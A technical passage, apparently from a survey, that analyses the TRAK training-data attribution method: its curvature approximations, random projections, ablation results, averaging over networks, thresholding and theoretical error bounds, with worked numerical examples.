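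Here ρ_j is the share of the wrong-class probability that falls on class j. The gradient feature is a comparison of the correct class with a weighted average of the other classes, so every logit contributes to it. Park and colleagues prefer this to an earlier approach that splits a C-class problem into C² two-class problems, or a million for ImageNet's thousand classes. Reducing the task to a single problem requires the correct label of every example, including the test example.

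Each example now contributes one outer product, p(1 − p) g gᵀ, to the Gauss–Newton matrix. If we split the model at the logits instead, its contribution can have rank up to C − 1. Korbit and Zanon (2026), in *Fast Gauss-Newton for Multiclass Cross-Entropy*, worked out the exact difference while looking for a faster way to train classifiers. In the notation used here, the contribution of one example to the full matrix is

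p(1 − p) g gᵀ + (1 − p) Σ_{j≠y} ρ_j (∇s_j − m)(∇s_j − m)ᵀ,

where m = Σ_{j≠y} ρ_j ∇s_j is the average competitor gradient. The sum on the right is a covariance among the wrong classes. It comes from the curvature of the log-sum-exp term in the margin. Moving the competitors' logits apart raises that term even if their weighted average stays the same, and a linearized margin misses this. The loss and its gradient are the same for both splits.

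With two classes there is only one competitor, so the covariance is zero. With more classes, the loss of curvature depends on how the model distributes its errors. Take a ten-class model that gives the correct class p = 0.9. We can measure each part by its trace in the space of logits, meaning the total curvature before the network's gradients enter:

| Remaining probability of 0.1 | Kept part | Dropped part | Share dropped |
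|---|---|---|---|
| Nine tenths on one competitor, the rest spread evenly | 0.163 | 0.019 | 10% |
| Spread evenly over nine competitors | 0.100 | 0.089 | 47% |

Korbit and Zanon note that the dropped part becomes small when the model is confident, but the kept part shrinks at the same rate. If the remaining probability is spread evenly over the competing classes, the share dropped is still 45% at p = 0.99. How much the dropped part matters for the parameters depends on how differently the competing classes' logits respond to parameter changes. If those logits all had the same gradient, the dropped part would vanish no matter how evenly the probability was spread.

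The reduction therefore introduces an approximation even when the network is linear. In a multi-class linear classifier, the logits are linear in the weights, so the split at the logits gives the exact Hessian. But the margin contains the log-sum-exp term, so its gradient changes with the weights. Tong and colleagues therefore treat this model as nonlinear in their experiments. Korbit and Zanon found that training with the reduced matrix gave about the same test accuracy on CIFAR-100 as training with the full one. This is only weak evidence that the reduced matrix works as well for attribution, because an optimizer can correct a poor step later, whereas an influence estimate uses its curvature matrix once.

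For models that solve several classification problems at once, Park and colleagues add up the margins. CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, has one margin for finding the caption of an image and another for finding the image of a caption. A language model that fills in masked words has one for each masked token. The reduction to logistic regression is no longer exact for these models, because the loss is a sum of logistic losses, which the sum of the margins doesn't determine. Margins of 3 and −3 have the same sum as two margins of 0, for instance, but give a total loss of 3.10 instead of 1.39.

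### Projecting the gradients

The linearized regression has as many inputs as the network has parameters. BERT-base has about 110 million, so storing one gradient for each of the 50,000 QNLI examples would take about 22 terabytes at four bytes per number. TRAK shortens each gradient with a random projection,

φ(z) = Pᵀ g(z),

where P has d rows and k columns of independent standard normal numbers, and k is much smaller than d. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, such a projection approximately preserves the dot products between gradients with high probability, up to a common factor of k. The factor cancels in the score, where P appears twice outside the inverse and twice inside it.

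We can also view the projection as restricting the parameters to points θ* + Pu, where u is a vector of length k. By the chain rule, the gradient of the margin with respect to u is Pᵀg, the projected gradient. The projected regression is therefore the linearized problem with parameter changes confined to a random k-dimensional subspace.

Park and colleagues justify the projection through the course of training. Under gradient descent with very small steps and fixed gradients, the margin of an example z changes at the rate

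df(z)/dt = Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ) gᵢᵀg(z).

The training path depends on the gradients only through their dot products, so a projection that preserves those products also approximately preserves the path. This argument doesn't bound the error in the inverse matrix used in the Newton formula.

Let Φ be the n × k matrix whose rows are the projected training gradients. In the projected regression, the Newton formula is

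φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀRΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ (1 − pᵢ) / (1 − hᵢ),

where R is the diagonal matrix of the weights pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Park and colleagues leave out R and the denominator, neither of which improved the LDS in their tests. The result is the TRAK score for a single model:

score(z, zᵢ) = φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ (1 − pᵢ).

Without R, the score is no longer on the scale of the leave-one-out effect. For a negative in group B, the score is (−1/20) × 0.9 = −0.045, compared with an exact effect of −0.693.

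Park and colleagues acknowledge precedents for both of TRAK's main ingredients. Wojnowicz and co-workers used random projections in 2016 to speed up classical influence estimates for generalized linear models. Achille and co-workers computed influence functions from linearized networks in 2021. Unlike TRAK, which uses the trained network as it is, their method modified the activations, loss and regularization to make the linear approximation work better.

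### The algorithm and its cost

For one trained network, the computation has four steps:

1. Run each training example through the network, record pᵢ and compute the gradient of its margin.
2. Project the gradient and store it as a row of Φ.
3. Compute ΦᵀΦ and invert it.
4. For each test example, compute φ(z) with the same matrix P and multiply it by the inverse, by each φᵢ and by 1 − pᵢ.

The full method repeats this for several networks and averages over them. Each network is trained on a random subset of the data and has its own projection.

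Most of TRAK's computation goes into training the networks and computing one gradient per example for each network. TRAK doesn't require the network's second derivatives, whereas the influence-function implementation that Park and colleagues used for comparison needs thousands of Hessian-vector products for each test example. On one A100 GPU, TRAK took about 20 minutes for CIFAR-10 with 20 networks and 640 minutes for QNLI with 10 networks, including training.

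For a network with 300 million weights, storing the projection matrix P would take more than a terabyte, even with only 1,024 output dimensions. Park and colleagues therefore wrote a GPU program that generates the entries of P from a pseudorandom sequence as needed instead of storing them. On their hardware, this was more than 200 times faster than generating the matrix block by block, and projection dimensions of up to 80,000 added little to the running time.

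They used between 4,000 and 20,000 dimensions in most experiments. The storage figures below assume four bytes per number and apply to one network:

| Dataset | Network | Training examples | k | Size of Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 (cats and dogs from CIFAR-10) | ResNet-9 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 0.16 GB |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-9 | 50,000 | 20,000 | 4 GB |
| QNLI | BERT-base | 50,000 | 4,000 | 0.8 GB |
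| FTRACE-TREX (factual statements) | mT5-small | 1.56 million | 4,000 | 25 GB |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | about 1.3 million | 15,000 | about 78 GB |

They also used 20,000 dimensions for CLIP, but only 1,000 for Living-17, a 17-class dataset drawn from ImageNet. The matrix to invert has k² entries regardless of dataset size, and takes up 1.6 GB at k = 20,000. In every row k is smaller than n, as it must be for ΦᵀΦ to be invertible without damping.

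### Assumptions and practice

The Newton formula requires the total gradient to be zero at θ*, but training stops after a fixed number of epochs, 24 for the CIFAR-10 networks and 15 for ImageNet. If a gradient G remains, a full Newton step also contains the term −H₋ᵢ⁻¹G, which TRAK leaves out. This term is the change from training for longer, and it is almost the same whichever example we remove.

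In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) argue that users should want this, since the effect of longer training is a nuisance when the question is about one example. TRAK also works fairly well on networks whose training is stopped early. When Park and colleagues computed scores from CIFAR-10 networks, the LDS was 0.100 after one epoch of training, 0.265 after 10 and 0.308 after 25.

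Weight decay is easier to account for. The image classifiers and the CLIP model were all trained with it, which adds a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss. At the minimum, Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ) gᵢ then equals λθ* instead of zero. The penalty stays in the objective when we delete an example, so the slope of the remaining objective is still (1 − pᵢ) gᵢ and the numerator of the formula doesn't change. The penalty does add λ times the identity to the curvature. Tong and colleagues show that this term becomes a multiple of PᵀP after projection, which TRAK omits.

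Training for the ImageNet networks also used label smoothing, which gives every wrong class a small target probability. The loss then depends on how the model divides its probability among the wrong classes as well as on the margin.

A more basic problem is that the unpenalized loss may have no stationary point when there are more parameters than examples. If the n gradient features are linearly independent, which is possible when d ≥ n, the sum Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ) gᵢ can never be zero because its weights are all positive. Some direction in parameter space then raises every linearized margin at once, and moving along it always lowers the loss. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) describes the same situation for ordinary logistic regression, where the loss on perfectly linearly separable classes approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit.

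So in a large network, two of the assumptions conflict. Without weight decay, training can't have reached a minimum if the gradients are independent. With weight decay, the linearized problem has exactly one minimum, but the formula should then contain the penalty. Random projection makes the matrix invertible by reducing the number of inputs below n, but it doesn't make the original gradients sum to zero. Tong and colleagues avoid the conflict in their main theorems by assuming fewer parameters than examples and a unique minimum. For larger models, they outline a version with a ridge penalty but don't extend the full theory to it.

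Even with a penalty, the network's loss can have many minima, so retraining from a random start may not reach the one near θ*. Bae and colleagues measured these sources of disagreement separately for influence functions with a damped Gauss–Newton matrix. Most of the difference from leave-one-out retraining came from the starting point, damping, which keeps the parameters near their old values, and incomplete training. Linearizing the response to the removal and solving the linear system approximately caused errors at least ten times smaller for most of their networks.

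The linearized regression also holds the gradient features fixed when it refits without an example. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) proves that the gradient kernel stays constant during training in the limit of infinite width. At finite width, the kernel changes. In the w² version of the two-group example, removing one negative from group B raises w from 1.482 to 1.700, which makes every gradient feature in that group 15% larger. The linear model can still reach the exact new margin because each group has its own parameter, but it generally can't when examples share parameters.

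There is good evidence that the gradients at the end of training describe the trained network well. Long found that linear classifiers trained on the gradients of small image networks to tell cats from dogs had much lower test error when the gradients were taken after training rather than before it. Most of the improvement came within a few epochs, so for much of training the network was in effect fitting a linear model to features it had already learned. *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that refitting the after kernel, which is computed from the gradients after training, on the network's own training examples nearly reproduces the network's accuracy.

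TRAK also needs the features to stay the same when the training data change. *Limitations of the NTK* finds that the after kernel keeps improving as the training set grows, so a network trained on half the data, as in the LDS test, has different gradient features. Removing one example out of 50,000 should change the features very little, but the effect TRAK estimates is also very small, so the size of the change doesn't by itself justify ignoring it.

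The features also do not always settle by the end of training. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) finds signs that a ResNet's kernel was still changing, and notes that earlier studies disagree about whether it stabilizes. Park and colleagues describe TRAK as a model of the later phase of training, when the features are roughly constant. They leave open how much of the remaining error comes from the early phase, when the network learns those features.

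## Which terms the TRAK score keeps, drops and averages

For a single network, TRAK computes φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ (1 − pᵢ), which is the Newton formula without the denominator 1 − hᵢ or the weight matrix R. Dropping the denominator merely turns the Newton estimate into an influence function. Dropping R has a larger effect because it changes the curvature matrix.

### A logistic gradient with least-squares curvature

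A Gauss–Newton matrix weights each outer product by the second derivative of the loss with respect to the margin. This weight is p(1 − p) for the logistic loss and 1 for a squared loss ½(t − f)² with target t. ΦᵀΦ weights every outer product by 1, so it is the Gauss–Newton matrix of a squared loss on the margin, while the factor 1 − pᵢ comes from the logistic loss.

The two parts do belong to a single regression, whose influence function is the TRAK score. The regression fits the linearized model by least squares, giving each training example zᵢ a target that exceeds the network's margin by 1 − pᵢ. At θ*, the squared loss has the same slope as the logistic loss on every example, so θ* minimizes both linearized losses or neither. In the score, φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ is the change in the fitted value at z when the target of zᵢ rises by one, and 1 − pᵢ is the residual of zᵢ.

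In the two-group example, without projection, the gradient Gram matrix has the entries 10 and 20, where the Hessian has 2.1 and 1.8. The scores for one model trained on all the data are:

| Removed example | Exact effect | Influence function (with R) | TRAK score (without R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, label +1 | +0.154 | +0.143 | +0.030 |
| A, label −1 | −0.405 | −0.333 | −0.070 |
| B, label +1 | +0.057 | +0.056 | +0.005 |
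| B, label −1 | −0.693 | −0.500 | −0.045 |

TRAK ranks the negatives in the wrong order. Removing a negative from group B changes the test margin most, but those in group A get the larger scores. Restoring the denominator gives −0.078 and −0.047, which leaves the order wrong, while restoring R corrects it.

Each TRAK score here equals the influence function multiplied by p(1 − p), which is 0.21 in group A and 0.09 in group B. Leaving out R therefore shrinks the scores most where the model is most confident.

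This mistake would hardly lower the LDS. Over random halves of the 30 examples, the sums of TRAK scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the sums of influence function values. Most of this agreement arises because the TRAK scores within each group are proportional to the influence function values.

### Is TRAK an empirical Fisher method?

Ley, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Group Data Attribution*, speed up attribution by scoring groups of training examples instead of single ones. To extend TRAK in this way, they describe it as an influence function with an empirical Fisher matrix. The empirical Fisher weights are (1 − p)², whereas TRAK's are all 1, so they bring in a temperature T that divides the margin before it enters the loss. The outer product of an example's loss gradient then becomes

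((1 − p_T)² / T²) g gᵀ, with p_T = 1/(1 + exp(−f/T)).

As T grows, p_T approaches ½ and the factor in front approaches 1/(4T²) for every example, so in the limit the empirical Fisher matrix is proportional to the gradient Gram matrix. Ley and colleagues regard the temperature as a rescaling that one can apply after training, and conclude that the two methods are equivalent.

The limit is correct, but the Gauss–Newton weights p(1 − p) also approach a constant, ¼, so the same argument would make TRAK a Gauss–Newton method just as well as an empirical Fisher method. The argument also applies the high temperature only to the matrix. TRAK keeps the factor 1 − pᵢ in the training gradient at the ordinary temperature. At a very high temperature, this factor would be ½ for every example and would not affect the ranking.

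θ* is also not generally a minimum of the rescaled loss. In group A of the two-group example, weights of ½ give 7 × ½ − 3 × ½ = 2, but the stationarity condition requires zero. At the ordinary temperature, the equivalence is guaranteed if all training examples have the same p, but this is not normally true for a trained network.

Wang and colleagues instead base the similarity they see between the two methods on the limit in which both matrices approach the true Fisher matrix. They include R in their TRAK formula and acknowledge in a footnote that the practical version omits it. Their algebra therefore relates the empirical Fisher to the derived formula, not the implemented one.

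In a two-class problem, the empirical Fisher matrix equals the Gauss–Newton matrix if the model's probabilities match the label frequencies at every input. The two-group example meets this condition, so the empirical Fisher matrix has the same entries as the Hessian, 2.1 and 1.8. This matrix gives −0.333 and −0.500 for the negatives, which is the right order.

More data would not correct the implemented score. If we copied every example in the two groups a thousand times, the average weight in ΦᵀΦ would still be 1, and TRAK would still put the negatives in the wrong order. With more than two classes, even ΦᵀRΦ generally does not converge to the limit, because the true Fisher matrix includes the covariance among the wrong classes that Korbit and Zanon calculated, and a margin split omits it.

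These conditions are sufficient for each equivalence:

| Scores compared | Condition on p |
|---|---|
| Implemented TRAK and Gauss–Newton influence, up to a constant | p(1 − p) is the same for all examples |
| Implemented TRAK and empirical Fisher influence, up to a constant | p is the same for all examples |
| TRAK with R (no denominator) and empirical Fisher influence | Two classes, with probabilities equal to label frequencies at every input |

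The evidence is mixed on whether TRAK and empirical Fisher influence behave alike in practice. Wang and colleagues derived a rule for choosing the damping of an empirical Fisher influence function without retraining, and it also worked well for TRAK in their tests. Ley and colleagues, however, got very different results from the two methods when they flipped some training labels and measured how early the mislabeled examples appeared in each method's ranking. A random ranking scores about 0.5 on this measure. Empirical Fisher influence scored 0.630 on CIFAR-10 and 0.667 on QNLI, while TRAK scored 0.501 and 0.500.

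Both methods used the same small projections, of 64 and 32 dimensions. Ley and colleagues suspect that their ensemble of ten networks was too small for TRAK. The methods also trained those networks differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the matrix, but it gives little reason to treat the two as interchangeable.

### Removing and restoring terms

Park and colleagues tested the terms in an ablation, an experiment that changes one component of a method at a time. They used ResNet-9 networks on CIFAR-2, with projections to 2,000 dimensions and no soft-thresholding. For each variant they recomputed the scores and measured the LDS:

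| Variant | LDS |
|---|---|
| As implemented, before thresholding | 0.499 |
| With the leverage denominator | 0.499 |
| With R and the leverage denominator | 0.430 |
| With the two factors averaged jointly over models | 0.416 |
| With R | 0.403 |
| Without the factor 1 − pᵢ | 0.391 |
| Without the inverse matrix | 0.056 |

In their main text, Park and colleagues say they omit both terms because these have little effect on the estimates. That fits the denominator, but R lowers the LDS by almost a fifth.

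The leverages add up to k, so with 2,000 dimensions and 10,000 examples they average 0.2, and leaving out the denominator removes a noticeable part of a typical score. The LDS would stay the same if the leverages were similar across examples, so the result for the denominator doesn't mean that they are small. At the settings Park and colleagues normally use, the average is 0.4 for both CIFAR-2 and CIFAR-10, 0.08 for QNLI and about 0.01 for ImageNet. The omission therefore changes the estimated size of effects much more on some datasets than on others.

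The inverse matrix is by far the most important component. Leaving it out of the two-group example still puts the negatives in the right order, at −0.7 and −0.9, because the curvatures of 2.1 and 1.8 are almost equal. In deep networks the curvature is very uneven. Wang and colleagues cite work showing that many eigenvalues of the Hessian and Fisher matrices are close to zero, so an inverse greatly changes the weight of different directions. Because the example's curvature is so much more even than a network's, the example shows that dropping R can reverse an order, but not how often this happens in a network.

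The ablation covers one dataset, one architecture and one projection dimension. Park and colleagues suggest that R and the leverages may improve the score outside classification.

### Why a term the theory requires might hurt

The ablation doesn't show why R lowers the LDS, so what follows is conjecture.

R may concentrate the curvature in too few examples. An example with p = 0.8 has a weight of 0.16, and one with p = 0.999 has a weight of about 0.001. If a network fits most examples almost perfectly, the remaining few supply nearly all of ΦᵀRΦ. Those few may not span all 2,000 dimensions, in which case the matrix would be close to singular and its inverse would amplify small errors in the gradients.

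TRAK's use of random halves would make this worse. Each network trains on 5,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-2 images, but Φ contains the gradients of all of them. The network's probabilities will tend to be less extreme on images it wasn't trained on. With R, those images could therefore dominate the curvature matrix, although they aren't part of that network's training loss. Without R, all images get equal weight.

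Two results fit this explanation. Adding the denominator raises the LDS from 0.403 to 0.430 when R is present, but has no effect when R is absent. If a minority of examples supplied most of the curvature, their leverages would be much higher than the rest, and dividing by 1 − hᵢ would change the order of the scores. Wang and colleagues found that TRAK becomes more sensitive to damping as the projection dimension grows, which they attribute to the matrix being closer to singular. With 8,192 dimensions, TRAK did poorly under weak damping, but once the damping was tuned, larger projections gave a better LDS.

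Another possible explanation is that TRAK leaves out the curvature from weight decay, which remains as p approaches 1. Without it, the R-weighted matrix shrinks towards zero as the network becomes more confident, whereas ΦᵀΦ has no such dependence on p. If either explanation is right, tuning the damping separately for the versions with and without R should close much of the gap between them.

Another possibility is that R describes the curvature correctly, but only near θ*. The LDS compares networks trained on different halves of the data, whose parameters can be far apart. If leaving an example out of training lowers its probability from 0.999 to 0.9, its weight rises about ninetyfold. A constant weight might then approximate the average over the whole change better than the weight at θ* does. Damping alone would not necessarily fix this problem, which should matter less when only one example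 is removed.

### Averaging over networks trained on halves

A single network gives a poor estimate. On CIFAR-2 with 4,000 dimensions, the LDS was 0.096 with one network and 0.203 with five. Several of the averaged estimates can come from checkpoints of the same training run. Park and colleagues averaged over 100 checkpoints on CIFAR-10 and got an LDS of 0.355 when each came from its own run, and 0.329 when they came from only five.

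The LDS measures something close to the leave-one-out effect averaged over random subsets, so training on random halves of the data suits it. Because an estimate from one network applies to only one training set, Park and colleagues average estimates from networks trained on many. They also intend the averaging to handle duplicates and other redundant data better.

Training each network on a random half of the data also raises the factor 1 − pᵢ for images that networks can only memorize, so these images keep a substantial weight. If a network gives an unusual image p = 0.99 after training on it and p = 0.4 otherwise, the average of 1 − p over random halves is about 0.305, compared with 0.01 for networks trained on all the data.

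Strictly speaking, a network's estimate should count only for the examples it trained on, because the formula describes a removal. Park and colleagues found that the LDS was slightly better when every network scored all n examples. A Newton step for adding an example helps to explain why this works. Starting from a minimum without zᵢ, one step on the loss that includes it changes the margin of z by

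g(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ (1 − pᵢ) / (1 + hᵢ),

where H and hᵢ now use the Hessian without zᵢ. The numerator has the same form and sign as for a removal. Only the denominator differs, and TRAK drops it in any case.

To combine M networks, TRAK averages the two factors of the score separately and then multiplies the averages:

[ (1/M) Σₘ φₘ(z)ᵀ (ΦₘᵀΦₘ)⁻¹ φₘ,ᵢ ] × [ (1/M) Σₘ (1 − pₘ,ᵢ) ].

Park and colleagues average the factors separately across networks, rather than taking the more obvious average of each network's full score. They give numerical stability as their main reason, and the ablation supports the choice, with an LDS of 0.499 for separate averaging against 0.416 for averaging full scores.

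The separate and joint averages don't converge to the same value. Tong and colleagues show that the separate average equals the joint average minus the covariance of the two factors across networks. Suppose two networks give 1 − p values of 0.8 and 0.2 for a training example, and values of 0.1 and 0.5 for the other factor. The joint average is (0.08 + 0.10)/2 = 0.09, the separate average is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and the covariance is −0.06. Using more networks reduces random fluctuation but doesn't remove the separate average's bias relative to the joint average.

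This bias affects the size of the scores, but the LDS depends only on ranks. Tong and colleagues also find that the bias doesn't remove the gap in size between scores for closely matching examples and unrelated ones. The joint average isn't exact either, because each network's score is only an approximation.

Noise could account for the higher LDS of the separate average. If the errors in the two factors are independent, the variance of their product falls like 1/M in the joint average and like 1/M² in the separate average. This is again a conjecture, because both factors change with the half of the data on which the network trained and so may well be dependent.

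When Park and colleagues averaged the networks' matrices of gradient dot products before computing a single set of scores, the LDS on CIFAR-2 fell to 0.120. They infer that separate linear models describe the networks better than one model with an averaged kernel.

### Soft-thresholding

The final step moves every averaged score towards zero by a fixed amount t, and sets scores smaller than t in absolute value to zero. It rests on the assumption that a prediction depends on only a small part of the training set, so most small scores are noise. Park and colleagues found that this step helped on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not on the two-class tasks, CIFAR-2 and QNLI. They suggest that with more classes each prediction depends on fewer examples.

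In practice, the TRAK paper chooses how many scores to keep and sets t for each test example to match. For ImageNet it keeps 1,000 of about 1.3 million, because a class has about 1,300 training images on average. For CIFAR-10, if at least 20 networks have been trained to compute the scores, it keeps the number of scores that gives the best LDS on those networks. This needs no further training, because the networks were trained on random halves of the data, as the LDS requires.

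Tong and colleagues give a theoretical reason for thresholding. A threshold t slightly above the typical size of scores for unrelated examples removes those scores and keeps the much larger scores of closely related examples, though it distorts exact sizes and rankings.

Thresholding can discard effects that are small individually but large together. In the two-group example, a threshold of 0.01 would set the scores of all 18 positives in group B to zero. Removing any one of them lowers the test margin by 0.057, but removing nine would lower it by log 2, or 0.693. Removing one of the group's negatives would raise it by the same amount.

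## How much error each step of TRAK adds

The ablation measures how each term affects the LDS, not how far a single score is from the effect it estimates. Tong and colleagues analyze that distance mathematically, bounding the error at the linearization, Newton step and random projection stages. Their formula includes R and the leverage denominator, so the results cover TRAK as derived, not as implemented.

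### The setting

Their model has fewer parameters than training examples (d < n), and both numbers are large. The training examples are independent draws from a distribution that the model matches exactly at some true parameter vector with norm B. Scaling the inputs keeps the margins at an ordinary size as the model grows.

The Hessian must also be well conditioned, meaning that its largest and smallest eigenvalues differ by at most a constant factor, and the second derivative of the loss with respect to the margin must stay above some positive constant. For the logistic loss this derivative is p(1 − p), so the model can't be almost certain about any training example. A large classifier that has fitted its training set has more parameters than examples, very uneven curvature and many probabilities close to 1, so it violates all of these conditions.

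Tong and colleagues compare two extreme cases. In one, the test example is a copy of the training example that we remove. In the other, the test example is independent of the whole training set. Up to logarithmic factors and arbitrarily small powers of n, the sizes are:

| Quantity | Effect on a copy of the removed example | Effect on an unrelated example |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | B²/n | B/n |
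| Error from linearization | B²/n | B/n |
| Error from the Newton step | B²/(n√n) | B/(n√n) |
| Size of the score after projection | (B²/n) × (k/d) | (B/n) × √(k/d) |

### Linearization and the Newton step

The linearization error can be as large as the effect being estimated, and more data doesn't reduce the relative error because both shrink at the same rate. The error comes from leaving out the part of the Hessian that contains the model's second derivatives. The assumptions allow this part to be as large as the Gauss–Newton part, in which case the estimate omits half of the curvature and is wrong by a factor of two. In a two-class linear classifier, these derivatives are zero, so there is no linearization error.

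The Newton step adds an error about √n times smaller than the effect it estimates. A small error is expected because the linearized problem is a convex logistic regression, where one Newton step is accurate if there are many examples per parameter.

Tong and colleagues checked the theory on a simulated three-class linear classifier with 100 input features and 200 parameters, whose margin is nonlinear in the weights. They measured the absolute size of the effects, and compared the low end for copies (the 5th percentile) with the high end for unrelated examples (the 95th percentile). A ratio above 1 means that the two groups hardly overlap:

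| Quantity | Copies, 5th percentile | Unrelated, 95th percentile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0.111 | 0.067 | 1.66 |
| After linearization | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| After the Newton step | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| Projected, k = 150 (0.75d) | 0.135 | 0.096 | 1.42 |
| Projected, k = 100 (0.5d) | 0.081 | 0.073 | 1.11 |
| Projected, k = 50 (0.25d) | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.89 |
| Projected, k = 20 (0.1d) | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.42 |

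Linearization made these effects 1.6 to 1.8 times too large. The margin split should produce an error in this direction because it omits the covariance among the wrong classes, which reduces the curvature in the matrix and makes its inverse larger. The inflation was fairly even, so the linearized effects still correlated well with the true ones. The Newton step caused almost no further change in the estimates.

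### Why projection shrinks some scores more than others

The two shrinkage factors, k/d and √(k/d), come from a property of the matrix that TRAK builds from its training gradients. For the implemented score, write

A = Φ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀ.

Multiplying Aᵢⱼ by 1 − pⱼ gives the score of training example j for the margin of training example i. The diagonal entries of A are the leverages of a least-squares regression on the projected gradients, so they average k/n, compared with d/n without projection. Projection therefore shrinks an example's typical score for itself to k/d of its value without projection.

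For the other entries we can use the fact that A × A = A. Reading off the diagonal gives

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ² = Aᵢᵢ,

so the squares in each row add up to that row's leverage. If the leverages are all close to k/n and k is much smaller than n, nearly all of this total is spread over the n − 1 off-diagonal entries. Their typical size is then √k/n. Without projection it would be √d/n, so these scores shrink by only √(k/d).

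Halving k should therefore halve the scores of copies but divide those of unrelated examples by only 1.4. In the simulation, going from 100 to 50 dimensions divided the scores of copies by 1.9 and those of unrelated examples by 1.6. Multiplying the unprojected ratio of 1.49 by √(k/d) gives predicted ratios of 1.29, 1.05, 0.75 and 0.47 for the four projections, close to the measured values.

Tong and colleagues require k to be much larger than d/B² to keep the two groups apart. Their assumptions limit the squared length of a gradient feature to logarithmic factors and spread it evenly over d directions, with about 1/B² in each. So d/B² is at most a logarithmic factor, and k only has to be large compared with that, not with d, which for BERT-base is 110 million against TRAK's k of 4,000. The matrix A leads to the same conclusion, since its diagonal entries exceed the typical off-diagonal ones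 by a factor of about √k. That factor is about 63 for 4,000 dimensions but only 4.5 for 20, which is too small to keep the tails apart in the simulation. The argument depends on even curvature, so it is unclear how far it extends to real networks.

Averaging over M networks also helps if each has its own independent projection, because the accidental scores of unrelated examples partly cancel while the scores of matching examples do not. For an average of full scores, Tong and colleagues find that the condition applies to Mk instead of k.

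### Finding influential examples without ranking them

A score can be useful even when its error is as large as the effect it estimates. Suppose that the true effects of matching examples lie between 40 and 60, those of unrelated examples lie between 0 and 4, and the approximation multiplies each by some factor between ½ and 2. The estimates then lie between 20 and 120 for matching examples and between 0 and 8 for unrelated ones. Every matching example still ranks above every unrelated one, but an example with an effect of 40 can easily rank above one with an effect of 60.

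This is how Tong and colleagues reconcile their error bounds with TRAK's success. They prove that linearized effects on copies stay at the order B²/n, so the error can't wipe them out, while the effects of unrelated examples stay at the lower order B/n. Between these extremes, they find that the effect scales with the correlation between the two inputs, so examples that closely resemble the test example should also stand out. In tests on CIFAR-10, linearization also distorted the sizes of effects but kept much of their ranking, and small projections weakened the ranking.

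This helps someone who wants to find the few most influential examples, but it explains less about the LDS. Over random halves of the data, the variance of a sum of scores is proportional to the sum of their squares. With B² of order d, a single copy of the test example contributes about (d/n)², while n unrelated examples with effects of about √d/n contribute d/n in total. The small effects together account for n/d times as much of the variance as the copy does, so a method could identify the copy every time and still have a low LDS.

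### Dot products and inverses

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma bounds the error only in the dot products between gradients. The score depends on gᵀC⁻¹g′, and the inverse can turn a tiny error in the dot products into a large error in the score.

Two training gradients are enough to show this. Let them be (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). The dot product of each with itself is 1.01, and their dot product with each other is 0.99. If we drop the second coordinate, all three become 1, a change of about 1%. The gradient Gram matrix of the original vectors is diagonal with entries 2 and 0.02. The similarity of the two examples is therefore

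1 × 1/2 − 0.1 × 0.1/0.02 = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0,

and the similarity of each to itself is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. After the second coordinate is gone, the matrix is the single number 2 and every similarity is 0.5. Half of each self-similarity came from a direction that contributes 1% of the gradient's squared length, because the curvature there is a hundred times smaller.

*A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) works out when a projection preserves such products. Without damping, the projected value equals the original for all gradients in the range of C, the space spanned by the vectors in its outer products, if and only if the projection sends no nonzero vector in that space to zero. This requires k to be at least the rank of C. If k is smaller, some nonzero gradient in the range projects to zero. Its similarity to itself is positive before the projection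 and zero after it, so no bound on the relative error can hold for all gradients.

In a network with more parameters than examples, the rank is usually about n, which is larger than the dimension of any projection Park and colleagues used. The theorem therefore means that the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma can't explain why their scores are good. It doesn't imply that the scores are bad, because it covers the worst case.

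### What happens when k reaches d or n

If k = d and the random matrix P is invertible, the projection has no effect at all. For an invertible C,

gᵀP(PᵀCP)⁻¹Pᵀg′ = gᵀP P⁻¹C⁻¹(Pᵀ)⁻¹Pᵀg′ = gᵀC⁻¹g′.

This is why the ratios in the simulation approach the unprojected value as k approaches d. It also means that all of the error comes from the dimensions that P discards, and none from rotating or stretching the gradients.

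A large network never gets that far, because k reaches n long before it reaches d. Suppose that k = n and the training gradients are linearly independent. Φ is then a square matrix that is almost surely invertible, so

Φ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀ = ΦΦ⁻¹(Φᵀ)⁻¹Φᵀ = I.

When k equals the number of training examples, each training example gets a score of 1 − pᵢ for itself and exactly zero for every other training example, even a near duplicate. A regression with as many parameters as examples can fit each target separately, so changing one target doesn't change the other fitted values. All leverages are 1, so the full Newton formula would divide by zero. For a larger k, ΦᵀΦ is singular, but replacing its inverse with a pseudoinverse still makes the hat matrix the identity.

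So without damping, a projection that satisfies the condition of Hu and colleagues preserves a score that is useless for measuring one training example's influence on another. Matching the unprojected formula is therefore not a sensible goal for such a network.

### Why the LDS rises and then falls

Park and colleagues found that the LDS eventually falls as the projection dimension k grows, although one would expect a larger projection to give a better score. They left the reason open, but the limit at k = n suggests one.

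For a new test example z, the similarities to the training examples form the vector a = Φ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(z). This is the shortest vector of coefficients that expresses the test gradient as a combination of training gradients, Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ = φ(z). Each projected dimension adds one equation that the n coefficients must satisfy. With few equations, the coefficients are small, but different gradients look alike. As the number of equations approaches n, they leave little choice of coefficients, which can become very large.

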